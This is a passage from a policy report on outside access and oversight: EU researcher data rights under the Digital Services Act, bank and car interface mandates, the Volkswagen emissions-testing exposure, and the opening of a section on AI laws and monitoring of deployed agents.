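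This kind of test does not measure everything users lost. The developer of uBlock Origin, which had tens of millions of users in Chrome, judged that it could not work properly under the new rules and offered a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite. The full version still runs in Firefox because Mozilla kept the old blocking interface. Google kept that interface in Chrome only for extensions that a company's administrators install on its staff's browsers, so employers can still run a monitor there that decides case by case, but home users cannot.

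### Why some replacements worked better

Chrome gave developers far more time than Apple did, but Apple's replacement preserved more of what they needed. Apple's framework still pauses an action and waits for the outside program to respond. A tool like Watcher, which sends doubtful actions to a language model for scoring, could work through that kind of interface if the deadline allowed it, but not through a list of rules written in advance, as in Chrome. A long overlap between the old and new interfaces gives developers time to adapt, but it doesn't restore capabilities that the new one lacks. Having no overlap can also do harm, as in 2005, when Microsoft blocked patching on 64-bit Windows before it had an equivalent ready. The damage stayed small mainly because 32-bit Windows still allowed the old method.

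Equal access for the vendor's own software matters because it gives the vendor a reason to notice faults. When Big Sur came out in November 2020, Apple had exempted more than 50 of its own programs from the network filters that outside firewalls use, so the firewalls could not see or block their traffic. Developers objected publicly, and Apple removed the exemption about three months later. Chrome's built-in protection against dangerous sites does not depend on the extension rules, so their limits never affected Google's own product. Microsoft plans a preview of Defender on its new platform in early 2027. Once Defender depends on the platform, a change that breaks Sophos or CrowdStrike is more likely to break Defender too. Paragraph 42 will also cover the interfaces Defender calls.

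Outside testing finds problems that the vendor misses. Dozens of security companies commented on the design of Microsoft's platform, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, and some had more than a year to try it before its general release. Apple publishes test versions of macOS, but these have not always prevented faults in the released versions. In October 2022, a late change in macOS Ventura stopped several security tools from accessing the files they needed to scan, and in September 2024, macOS Sequoia disrupted network connections on Macs running products from CrowdStrike and others. Apple fixed both faults in later updates.

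The effect of a regulator's attention is harder to isolate. Microsoft made its concession in 2006 only weeks after the Commission raised concerns, whereas the security companies had achieved little through months of complaints. Apple built a capable interface without any such pressure, but it sold no rival to the products that depended on its kernel and so had little to gain by weakening them. Microsoft, by contrast, competed with the security companies, and Google lost revenue to the blockers. Competition authorities set no conditions for Chrome's change. Google's concessions allowed more rules but did not let ordinary users' blockers decide on requests as they happened, as they had before.

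## A legal right to platform data in the European Union

Microsoft's 2009 undertaking bound one company and covered only the interfaces that its own security products used. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in October 2022, goes further. Article 40 requires the largest online services to give data to outside researchers, even if they share it with no one else.

The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large because they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 designated services, including social networks, online shops, app stores and the search engines Google and Bing. Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or companies' measures against them. The act's list of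 these risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children.

### Public posts and internal records

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, such as posts or product listings. Researchers apply directly to the company. They don't have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than the research needs. The company must then provide the data without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

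The company therefore makes the first decision on each application. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises most of the large platforms, but its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the regulator cannot request public data on a researcher's behalf. A researcher who is refused or gets no answer can report the company to a regulator or to the Commission. The Commission looks for signs that a company is failing researchers in general and does not rule on individual cases, so a complaint is more likely to help later applicants than the person who made it.

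Paragraph 4 covers internal data, which the public can't see. AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests in October 2025. It asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stop at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. Other researchers want to know which posts users have reported, or what a platform learned from its own experiments on users. Applicants for internal data must meet all the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They can work anywhere, as long as they study risks in the EU.

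A reporter at a commercial newspaper probably can't use either paragraph of Article 40, because both require independence from commercial interests. Article 40 therefore does little for the newsrooms that lost access when Meta closed CrowdTangle.

### How a request for internal data proceeds

Each member state has a regulator for the act, called the Digital Services Coordinator. A researcher can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base, but the latter always makes the decision. Meta, TikTok, X and Google all have their EU base in Ireland. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025), 15 of the 25 services designated by then were based there.

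The regulator has 80 working days to assess the application. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and how the researcher will access it. Otherwise it tells the researcher why it refused.

Article 40 then gives the company 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing the data over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a commercial objection should normally lead to a different method of access, not a refusal. For example, a regulator could require the researcher to work in a clean room.

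A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time To Deliver*, note that the company pays for this, the regulator does not have to take part, and the request remains valid if mediation fails. They calculate that the whole process can take up to 175 working days. van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, calculates 150, mainly because he allows 40 working days for mediation where they allow 65. The process can take longer than either total, because the regulator can extend its initial 80 days to a date it chooses. A company that denies the researcher is entitled to any data may also have to go through an Irish appeal process, according to the law firm Matheson's guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, published on Mondaq.

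The rules fix some of the faults researchers found in the Meta Content Library. Companies should not restrict the software researchers use for analysis, or make them delete or refresh their data, unless the regulator has set that condition. Under paragraph 4, Meta would need the regulator's agreement to do either.

The rules do less about what van de Kerkhof calls the data standoff, in which researchers have to specify the data they want but only the company knows what it holds. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. If a researcher asks for something outside the catalogue and the company says it has no such data, neither the researcher nor the regulator has a good way to check. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described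 the existing catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial.

### Four years without internal data

Paragraph 4 could not operate until the Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements a law. The Commission took more than two and a half years to adopt the act.

| Date | Event | Time since the DSA's adoption |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA | |
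| 2 July 2025 | The Commission adopts the delegated act | 2 years 8 months |
| 29 October 2025 | The delegated act takes effect | 3 years |
| 19 May 2026 | Regulators and companies meet to help launch the first requests | 3 years 7 months |
| 16 September 2026 | Weller reports that regulators have approved no applications | 3 years 11 months |

The procedure itself caused part of this delay. After the Commission adopted the delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states had three months to object, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had also spent two years consulting companies, regulators and researchers, and had tested the procedure in a pilot project.

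Researchers have applied for platform data less often than regulators were told to expect. In a 2025 Irish survey, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply within the first year. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next* puts the expected total at 602 requests. By May 2026, almost seven months into the first year, regulators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Survey respondents tend to overstate what they will do, and many researchers may have waited for somebody else to succeed first.

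By mid-September 2026, almost 11 months after applications opened, regulators had not approved any, so no researcher could have received internal data under paragraph 4. Regulators often go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider an approval.

One of the refusals is public. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application by a team from two Dutch universities that wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that it worked for a research organisation, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.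 It had also said too little about its commercial independence, data security, the amount of data it needed and what it would publish.

Two members of the team had taken part in the pilot project, so they probably knew more about the procedure than most applicants would. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of the result, including for applying before the regulators had published their guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Strict checks are easy to defend after Cambridge Analytica, which got its data through an academic's app, but they favour large universities that can spare such staff, and a small non-profit may be unable to meet them.

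### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission enforces Article 40 against the companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. All of its cases on researchers' access so far concern public data, because the companies had received no requests for internal data.

X was the first company to be fined. In July 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that X was denying researchers its public data, and on 5 December 2025 it confirmed this and fined the company €120 million. The fine also covered X's paid blue tick, which misled users, and its archive of advertisements. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains that X's terms of service prohibited researchers from scraping public information and that its application procedure put further obstacles in their way. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech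 Clash With US* (2025) reports that the fine was lower than expected but still likely to worsen relations with the White House. This suggests one reason the Commission might hesitate to impose a larger fine.

In response to the decision, X promised to give eligible researchers public data free of charge, screen their applications faster, and stop prohibiting them from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A European study as large as the false-news research that NetLab UFRJ priced at $72,500 could then get its data for free.

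The national regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, judged X's plan insufficient in June 2026 because of how X proposed to have the changes audited. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan in July. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an audit by an outside firm. That deadline is two and a half years after the preliminary findings and more than three years after some researchers lost access when X introduced its prices in 2023.

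In October 2025 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, for Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok. The companies' application procedures may be so burdensome that researchers get partial or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. Meta denies any breach and says it has already changed its data access tools to comply with the act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

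Meta has since settled another part of the same case. On 30 November 2026 it avoided a fine by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* also mentions better handling of users' complaints. These commitments help users, not researchers. AliExpress, the Chinese online shop, did make commitments on researchers' access, which the Commission made binding in June 2025.

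Researchers can also go to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, immediate access to public data about that month's German election. X contested the order, and the dispute was unresolved when Germany voted. A court can therefore act in weeks, while the Commission took 17 months to go from its preliminary findings on X to a decision. But a lawsuit costs money, and a company that delays access until after an election avoids most of the scrutiny.

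### Whether the supplied data is accurate

A right to data is of little use if the company supplies the wrong data, and researchers may not notice the error. In the best-known case, which predates the DSA, Facebook worked from 2018 with Social Science One, a project set up by American academics, to share data on the links people saw and clicked. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared this data with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content, and the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine.

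This was a serious gap for anyone studying misinformation, because people who show no political leaning online probably see and share different links from people who do. A study based only on users who showed a leaning would have overstated how political the average user was. Facebook apologised and called the omission an accident. There is little reason to doubt this, since a company that wanted to deceive researchers would hardly have published the report that exposed the error. But researchers had worked with the data for more than a year, and nothing in it revealed that half the users were missing, so Giglietto needed a second source to find out.

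TikTok's research interface has a different fault, which is that it omits some videos. In 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected lists of videos from TikTok data donated by volunteers and requested the details of each video through the interface. The interface returned nothing for one video in eight, for no apparent reason. The missing videos included advertisements, posts by TikTok's own account and everything from certain other accounts.

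The missing eighth was not a random sample. A random gap would have barely changed most averages, but with this one, someone who used the interface to study advertising, or one of the affected accounts, could conclude that videos the volunteers had seen did not exist. AI Forensics then checked ten of the missing videos every day and published the results, so that outsiders could see whether TikTok had repaired the fault. This simple conformance test needs no cooperation from TikTok beyond ordinary access to the interface. It works because the volunteers had recorded what they saw independently of what TikTok later supplied.

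Faulty public data can also make internal data harder to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who call TikTok's interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", included some public posts in their application because they could not get them reliably any other way. But under the delegated act, the regulator has to consider whether the data is available elsewhere. Van de Kerkhof points out that applicants may therefore have to evaluate the company's existing interface themselves and show that it is inadequate. Few research teams have time to do this before starting their own research.

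The delegated act asks companies to supply documentation with internal data, including logs of changes and codebooks that explain what each field means. This should help researchers notice when a company changes how it counts something. But documentation cannot reveal an error that the company has not found, and Facebook had not found its own until Giglietto asked. To find such errors, outsiders need data that the company did not supply. X's promise to let eligible researchers scrape its site may therefore be as useful as the free data, because they can compare the two.

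### Records afterwards or events as they happen

Nobody can use paragraph 4 to investigate an event that is happening now, because it gives a right to receive records only later. Even if everyone meets the deadlines and the company does not object, the regulator alone can take 80 working days, or nearly four months. If the regulator then lets the researcher connect through an interface, a long study could receive new data as it arrives.

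Paragraph 12 does give researchers a right to see data live, but only data that is already public, and only where the company finds it technically possible. AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the research group DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory tried to use this right in October 2025, when they asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country. More than 20 research organisations would share the lists, which would restore part of what Roose's automated account provided through CrowdTangle in 2020, with view counts instead of reaction counts.

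Neither paragraph lets an outsider delay or block anything. An operator's monitor needs that power, but researchers who study whether a platform favoured a candidate can do good work without it, using last month's data.

### ChatGPT and other AI assistants

The EU adopted the DSA a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the act has no category for AI assistants. It applies to them only if they count as a service it covers, such as a search engine.

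On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. So as of early December 2026, Article 40 does not yet oblige OpenAI to give researchers any data, and no other stand-alone AI assistant has a designation. The closest product already covered is Google's AI Overviews, which is part of a designated search engine.

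The designation took a long time, although OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the Commission had to settle whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is legally a search engine, and argues that the Commission should treat it as one.

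It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on the search function, which by then had 159.1 million users in the EU, and that most conversations with ChatGPT do not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But the act also requires companies to assess the risks of "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. Their argument is reasonable, since the same models can write answers with or without a web search, but neither the Commission nor a court has accepted it yet.

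Paragraph 12 may not give researchers much data from ChatGPT in any case, because its answers, unlike posts on X, are normally visible only to the person who asked. Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT tells people about an election, for example, would probably have to request internal data under paragraph 4. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful about that route and write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch had announced only a request, and Weller made clear in a talk in September, two weeks after their article, that regulators had not approved anyone.

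Coding agents are further from being covered. OpenAI makes both Codex and ChatGPT, but writing and running code is not a search function. A coding agent would itself have to qualify as an online platform or search engine and reach 45 million people a month in the EU, which has far fewer programmers than that.

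## A legal duty to keep an interface working in banking and cars

The Digital Services Act gives eligible researchers a right to request data from companies, but it sets few requirements for how well the interface that carries the data must work. Researchers had to discover for themselves that TikTok's interface omitted one video in eight. EU law on bank accounts regulates the interface itself, including how well it must perform, how early a bank must announce changes and what outsiders may do when it fails. EU law on cars requires manufacturers to keep a diagnostic port open to independent garages. The best-known case of outsiders exposing a manufacturer without using any interface it had built also involves cars.

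### What EU law requires of a bank's interface

Budgeting apps once read a customer's bank account by asking for the password, logging in as the customer and copying the figures from the screen. This practice, known as screen-scraping, could fail whenever the bank redesigned its website, and the bank could not reliably tell the app from the customer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018, gave licensed companies a right to access an account with its holder's consent. Some of these companies, often called fintechs, only read balances and transactions, while others start payments.

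The technical rules are in a separate regulation, 2018/389. Under the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, a bank may either build a dedicated interface for fintechs or let them use its customer interface. Most of the detailed duties apply to banks that build a dedicated interface.

Starting six months before launch, the bank must give its technical documentation free to any fintech that has a licence or has applied for one. It must also run a test facility, with support, where fintechs can test their software without sensitive data. After launch, it must announce any change to the specification at least three months ahead. In an emergency it may change the interface without that notice, but it must document the emergency and show the record to its regulator on request. Three months' notice is bearable for banks because they have little reason to redesign such an interface often,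 whereas Anthropic updates Claude Code on most days.

Advance notice doesn't help if an interface becomes slow, so the regulation also requires the dedicated interface to be as available and perform as well, at all times, as the website or app that the bank's own customers use. Fintechs must also get the same level of support. The bank must publish figures for both interfaces every quarter so that anyone can compare them.

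Like Microsoft's 2009 undertaking, this rule ties outsiders' access to something the company has its own reasons to maintain. The link is weaker in banking, because a bank's dedicated interface is separate software that can break while the customers' app keeps working. Keeping the two at parity therefore depends on someone measuring both.

The regulation is most specific about what happens when the interface fails. If a budgeting app requests last week's transactions and five requests in a row each go unanswered for 30 seconds, the app may presume that the interface is down. It can then use "fallback access", which means reading the account through the bank's customer website until the dedicated interface recovers. The app must still identify itself to the bank, so the bank knows who is reading the account, which it often didn't with screen-scraping. The app must also take only the data its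 service needs, log what it reads and, if asked, justify its use of the website to its regulator.

A bank's regulator can exempt it from maintaining this second route. To qualify, the dedicated interface must meet the parity rules, satisfy the fintechs that tested it, and have been in wide use for at least three months, and the bank must have fixed any problems promptly. *Common and secure open standards of communication*, the British version of these rules, requires the regulator to revoke the exemption if the interface falls short and problems stay unresolved for more than two consecutive weeks. The bank then has at most two months to provide the second route.

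This penalty is better designed than a fine because it gives fintechs another means of access. But it is slow enough that, in the worst case, a fintech could spend more than ten weeks with a failing interface and no alternative. Its customers would probably leave long before then.

### How banks complied

The regulation also forbids banks to create obstacles, such as demanding extra registrations or checking again whether the customer really consented. Another of its examples, compulsory redirection, caused particular trouble. Many banks sent customers from the fintech's app to the bank's own login page, which can be a harmless security step but can also make people give up if there are enough extra screens. The regulation states only that obstacles "may include" compulsory redirection, so a bank and a fintech could each cite it in their favor.

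In June 2020, nine months after the ban took effect, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2020) issued an opinion that clarified when redirection counts as an obstacle. Eight months later, in its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021), the EBA acknowledged that many banks had removed the obstacles but found that some had not. It told national regulators to act against those banks by 30 April 2021. If a bank then missed its regulator's deadline, the EBA (2021) expected tougher measures, including fines and the loss of the exemption from fallback access.

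These measures did not solve the problem. More than six years after the ban took effect, the agreed text of the EU's next payment rules (Council of the EU, 2026) states that fintechs are "still exposed to many unjustified obstacles" and that supervisors, too, remain unsure what the ban covers.

That passage justifies a new law and draws on fintechs' complaints, so it is weak evidence of how common the obstacles are. The same text says the EU lacks the data to measure even how many people use these services. Still, the complaints are revealing because they concern the vaguest of the duties. A regulator can easily check whether three months' notice was given, but it has to examine a login process closely to decide whether an extra screen is meant to protect customers or discourage them. Banks also compete with many of the companies that connect to them, so they have a reason to test how difficult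 they can make access before a regulator objects.

National regulators enforce the rules, and no single authority enforces them across the EU. A fintech that operates in ten countries may therefore have to make the same complaint to ten regulators.

### Availability and use in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom went further than the directive required. In 2017 its competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to adopt a common interface standard and to pay for a body to develop it, the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), now Open Banking Limited. EU law required banks only to follow standards from recognised organisations, so two banks could comply with interfaces that worked differently. Under the British order, a fintech could write most of its code once and use it with all nine banks, although five of them needed more time to comply when the system started in January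 2018.

OBIE (2026) points out that matching a customer interface that performs badly would still give fintechs poor service, so the British guidelines add a fixed benchmark to the parity test. OBIE's *Availability and performance* sets this benchmark at 0.5% downtime a quarter, or about 11 hours, including planned maintenance. Failures at the bank's hosting company count as downtime, but faults in a fintech's software do not.

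The figures banks publish can be very detailed. Isbank, a Turkish bank with a branch in London, listed its interface's availability for each day of September 2021. From the 2nd to the 30th, it was 100% every day except the 25th, when it fell to 97.92%. The interface was down for half an hour that day, which is well within the benchmark. The table also shows an error rate of zero, which could mean either that every request succeeded or that nobody made any requests.

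One small bank's figures are weak evidence about the whole system, and banks compile these figures themselves. But fintechs keep their own records of the requests they make, so they can notice if a bank claims its interface was available when it was not. Banks and fintechs must also report failures to the regulator. Researchers who relied on Facebook's link data had no comparable record of their own.

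Open Banking Limited counted more than 15 million users in July 2025, in a country with about 55 million adults. This use probably protects the interface better than the benchmark does, because an outage at a large bank interrupts services for many people within minutes, and they complain. A monitor with a few dozen users would not have that protection. The order accounts for only part of the growth, because some people would have signed up for a budgeting app or a cheaper way to pay even if it had relied on screen-scraping.

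### The next EU payment rules

The EU is replacing the directive with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Commission proposed both texts in June 2023, and negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The member states adopted them on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). In early November, Parliament still had to hold its final vote. The chair of the responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the texts unchanged.

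Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports a transition period of 18 to 21 months after the regulation is published. Banks will therefore not have to follow it before mid-2028, about five years after the Commission proposed it.

Several changes respond to the failures of the old rules:

- Parity will explicitly cover data as well as performance, so fintechs must get the account data that customers can see for themselves.
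- A list of forbidden obstacles will replace some of the guesswork, though it will not be exhaustive.
- Banks may not use fraud prevention or privacy law as a general reason to refuse access, and must justify each restriction with evidence from the case.
- The EBA will set standards for how quickly a bank must restore a failed interface, depending on how serious the failure is.

The third change matters most for the design of such laws. Fraud and privacy are real concerns, as privacy was when Facebook closed its interfaces, and a law that ignored them would harm customers. Under the new regulation, a bank can still cite them as reasons for a restriction, but it must prove them each time. Any restriction must also be limited in scope and duration, and fraud checks must treat fintechs no worse than the bank's own payment services.

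Fallback access looks likely to shrink. The Commission's original proposal dropped banks' general duty to maintain a permanent fallback, and the agreed text describes the dedicated interface as the primary route and gives fintechs no right to demand access through any other. *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists excessive reliance on fallback interfaces among the faults regulators must act on "without delay", which implies that some form of fallback will remain. Banks will save the cost of a second route, but fintechs will depend more on how fast regulators act, which has been the weakest part of the system so far.

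Regulators will also be able to exempt some banks from providing a dedicated interface, or any interface at all. The exemptions are meant for very small banks, or those whose customers have no use for fintech services. A duty that cost a small bank more than its customers gained would be hard to defend, but each exemption leaves some accounts inaccessible.

### The American rule and the price of access

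In the United States, consumers have had a statutory right to their financial data since 2010, under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, but the right depends on rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished only in October 2024. Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that the rules banned banks from charging for access and let fintechs use the data only for the service the customer had asked for. It adds that the rules applied to banks with at least $850 million in assets and covered transactions from the previous 24 months, and that the largest banks were to comply first, in April 2026.

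No bank has yet had to comply with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's open banking rules. Banking organisations sued, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority, and the bureau's new leadership decided to reconsider the rules. CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on four issues, including who may request data for a consumer and whether fees should cover a bank's costs. FindKnowDo's *Court Pauses CFPB's "Open Banking" Rule Pending Reconsideration* reports that a federal court in Kentucky then barred the bureau from enforcing the rules until it has finished reconsidering them. When the first compliance deadline passed, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) said the rule existed on paper but had no practical effect.

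The bureau once planned to speed up the replacement with an interim rule, according to American Banker's *CFPB to issue 'interim' final rule on 1033 open banking*. In August 2026 it instead sent an ordinary proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). The bureau had not yet released the text, and the public would still have to comment on it. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Experts interviewed by Berry (2026) in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* say that whichever side loses on fees will probably sue.

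Banks have a fair argument for fees. They pay to build, secure and run an interface that other companies profit from, and a bank that earns something from it has a reason to keep it working. Fintechs object that a bank can set a fee high enough to drive off a competitor without ever refusing access. Twitter's prices drove off researchers, whether or not the company intended that. A free allowance followed by charges would protect small users, but large ones could still be priced out unless the rule also capped the price.

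Without waiting for the rule, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told data aggregators in 2025 that it would begin to charge them. These companies connect fintechs to banks. By November it had signed agreements covering most of the requests it receives. Its customers' apps kept working, so a market can provide access without a binding rule. But the terms were negotiated with one powerful bank, and a small fintech has little bargaining power. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* adds that a lack of standardisation still holds back such services in the United States, a problem the British order largely solved by making its nine banks use one standard.

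### The diagnostic port and the Carglass ruling

A modern car has a standard socket, usually under the dashboard, that connects a mechanic's computer to the car's electronics. Regulators introduced it to control pollution, because a driver may not notice a faulty exhaust system. The United States has required it on all new cars since the 1996 model year. The EU followed with petrol cars in 2001 and diesels a few years later. Garages soon came to depend on the socket for repairs unrelated to exhaust gases.

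Article 61 of the EU's Regulation 2018/858 requires manufacturers to give independent garages unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access to diagnostic and repair information, and to make the car's data available through its diagnostic port. Some repairs also require the garage to send commands to the car. After replacing a windscreen, for example, a garage may have to recalibrate the lane-keeping camera behind the glass and then clear the fault codes. With read-only access, it could diagnose the car but not complete the repair.

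In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep through its mobile internet connection. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and later placed a security gateway between the diagnostic port and the internal network of its newer cars. An unregistered tool could still read data, but to send commands a garage had to register with the manufacturer, connect to its server over the internet, log in and pay for a subscription.

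The German workshop chain ATU and the windscreen company Carglass sued in Cologne, where the court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. On 5 October 2023, in case C-296/22, the Court ruled that a manufacturer may not impose conditions on access that are not in the regulation. The ruling covers sending commands as well as reading data. Fiat Chrysler had argued that it needed the gateway to protect its cars from attack, as international rules on vehicle cybersecurity require. But those rules expressly do not affect the laws on access, so the manufacturer must comply with both when securing its cars.

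The security concern was real. Although the attack on the Jeep did not come through the port, a malicious device plugged into it could do serious harm if the car obeyed any command it received. The court did not deny this risk or forbid gateways as such, but it left it to the legislature to decide which conditions garages must meet. The legislature had already set some. For example, the regulation lets manufacturers charge reasonable fees for repair information and requires special authorisation for garages that work on anti-theft systems.

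This is a stronger protection than a general ban on obstacles, because a court can compare a manufacturer's conditions with a written list. A manufacturer that wants to add a condition must first persuade lawmakers. But the list can become outdated as attackers find new methods, and a manufacturer may then have to wait for permission to close a real security gap. The protection also came late for the two companies, since Fiat Chrysler had been fitting its gateways for about five years when the Court ruled.

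### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Access rules can't guarantee that the data from a car's diagnostic port is accurate. Much of what a garage reads there comes from the manufacturer's own software, so a car whose software misrepresents its emissions can pass an inspection even if the port is fully open. Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions by attaching their own instruments to the exhaust pipe.

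The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted far more on the road than in official tests. It expected American diesels to do better because American limits were stricter, and hired a team at West Virginia University to measure them. The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Each car carried a portable analyser that sampled its exhaust on ordinary roads in California. The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, almost 4,000 kilometres. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, without naming the carmakers.

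They were mainly interested in nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The American limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Passed |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Passed |
| BMW X5 | Mostly at or below the limit, higher on long climbs | Passed |

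The BMW's result made the Volkswagen results much more convincing. If the portable equipment had been faulty, or the limit impossible to meet in real traffic, the BMW should have failed too. But the study did not show why the two Volkswagens polluted so much. A broken part or an unusual driving style could raise emissions, and the team had tested only one car of each model.

Volkswagen offered explanations of that kind to the regulators for more than a year. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to update their software. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, tested updated cars the following spring and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. It then altered the laboratory test by running one part repeatedly, and emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models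 without an explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation two weeks later. The software recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, emissions reached up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

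The researchers needed both a measurement that did not pass through Volkswagen's software and conditions that the software could not identify as a test. Official laboratories had also measured the exhaust directly, with better instruments, but the cars had passed. The laboratory test followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers, which the software could detect. Driving on roads with traffic, hills and corners did not follow that pattern.

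They also needed very little from Volkswagen. Anyone could buy or rent the cars, and the company could not block the tests by closing an account or changing an interface. But the researchers had no power to force an admission. Volkswagen made one sixteen months after their report, and only after regulators threatened to keep its new models off the market.

Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test in real traffic, using portable equipment, before they are approved. At first the test allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable equipment is less accurate and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. A car that polluted as much as the Jetta in the American study would still have failed by a wide margin.

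## What AI laws and voluntary agreements give outside overseers

None of the main AI laws and agreements in the European Union and the United States gives an outsider the right to attach a live monitor to a deployed agent. Depending on the law or agreement, outsiders get logs, published reports, an annual audit or a few weeks inside the company. Several of the legal duties have not yet taken effect, and so far companies have given the deepest access voluntarily.

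### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products and systems intended for listed areas such as education, hiring and the courts. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

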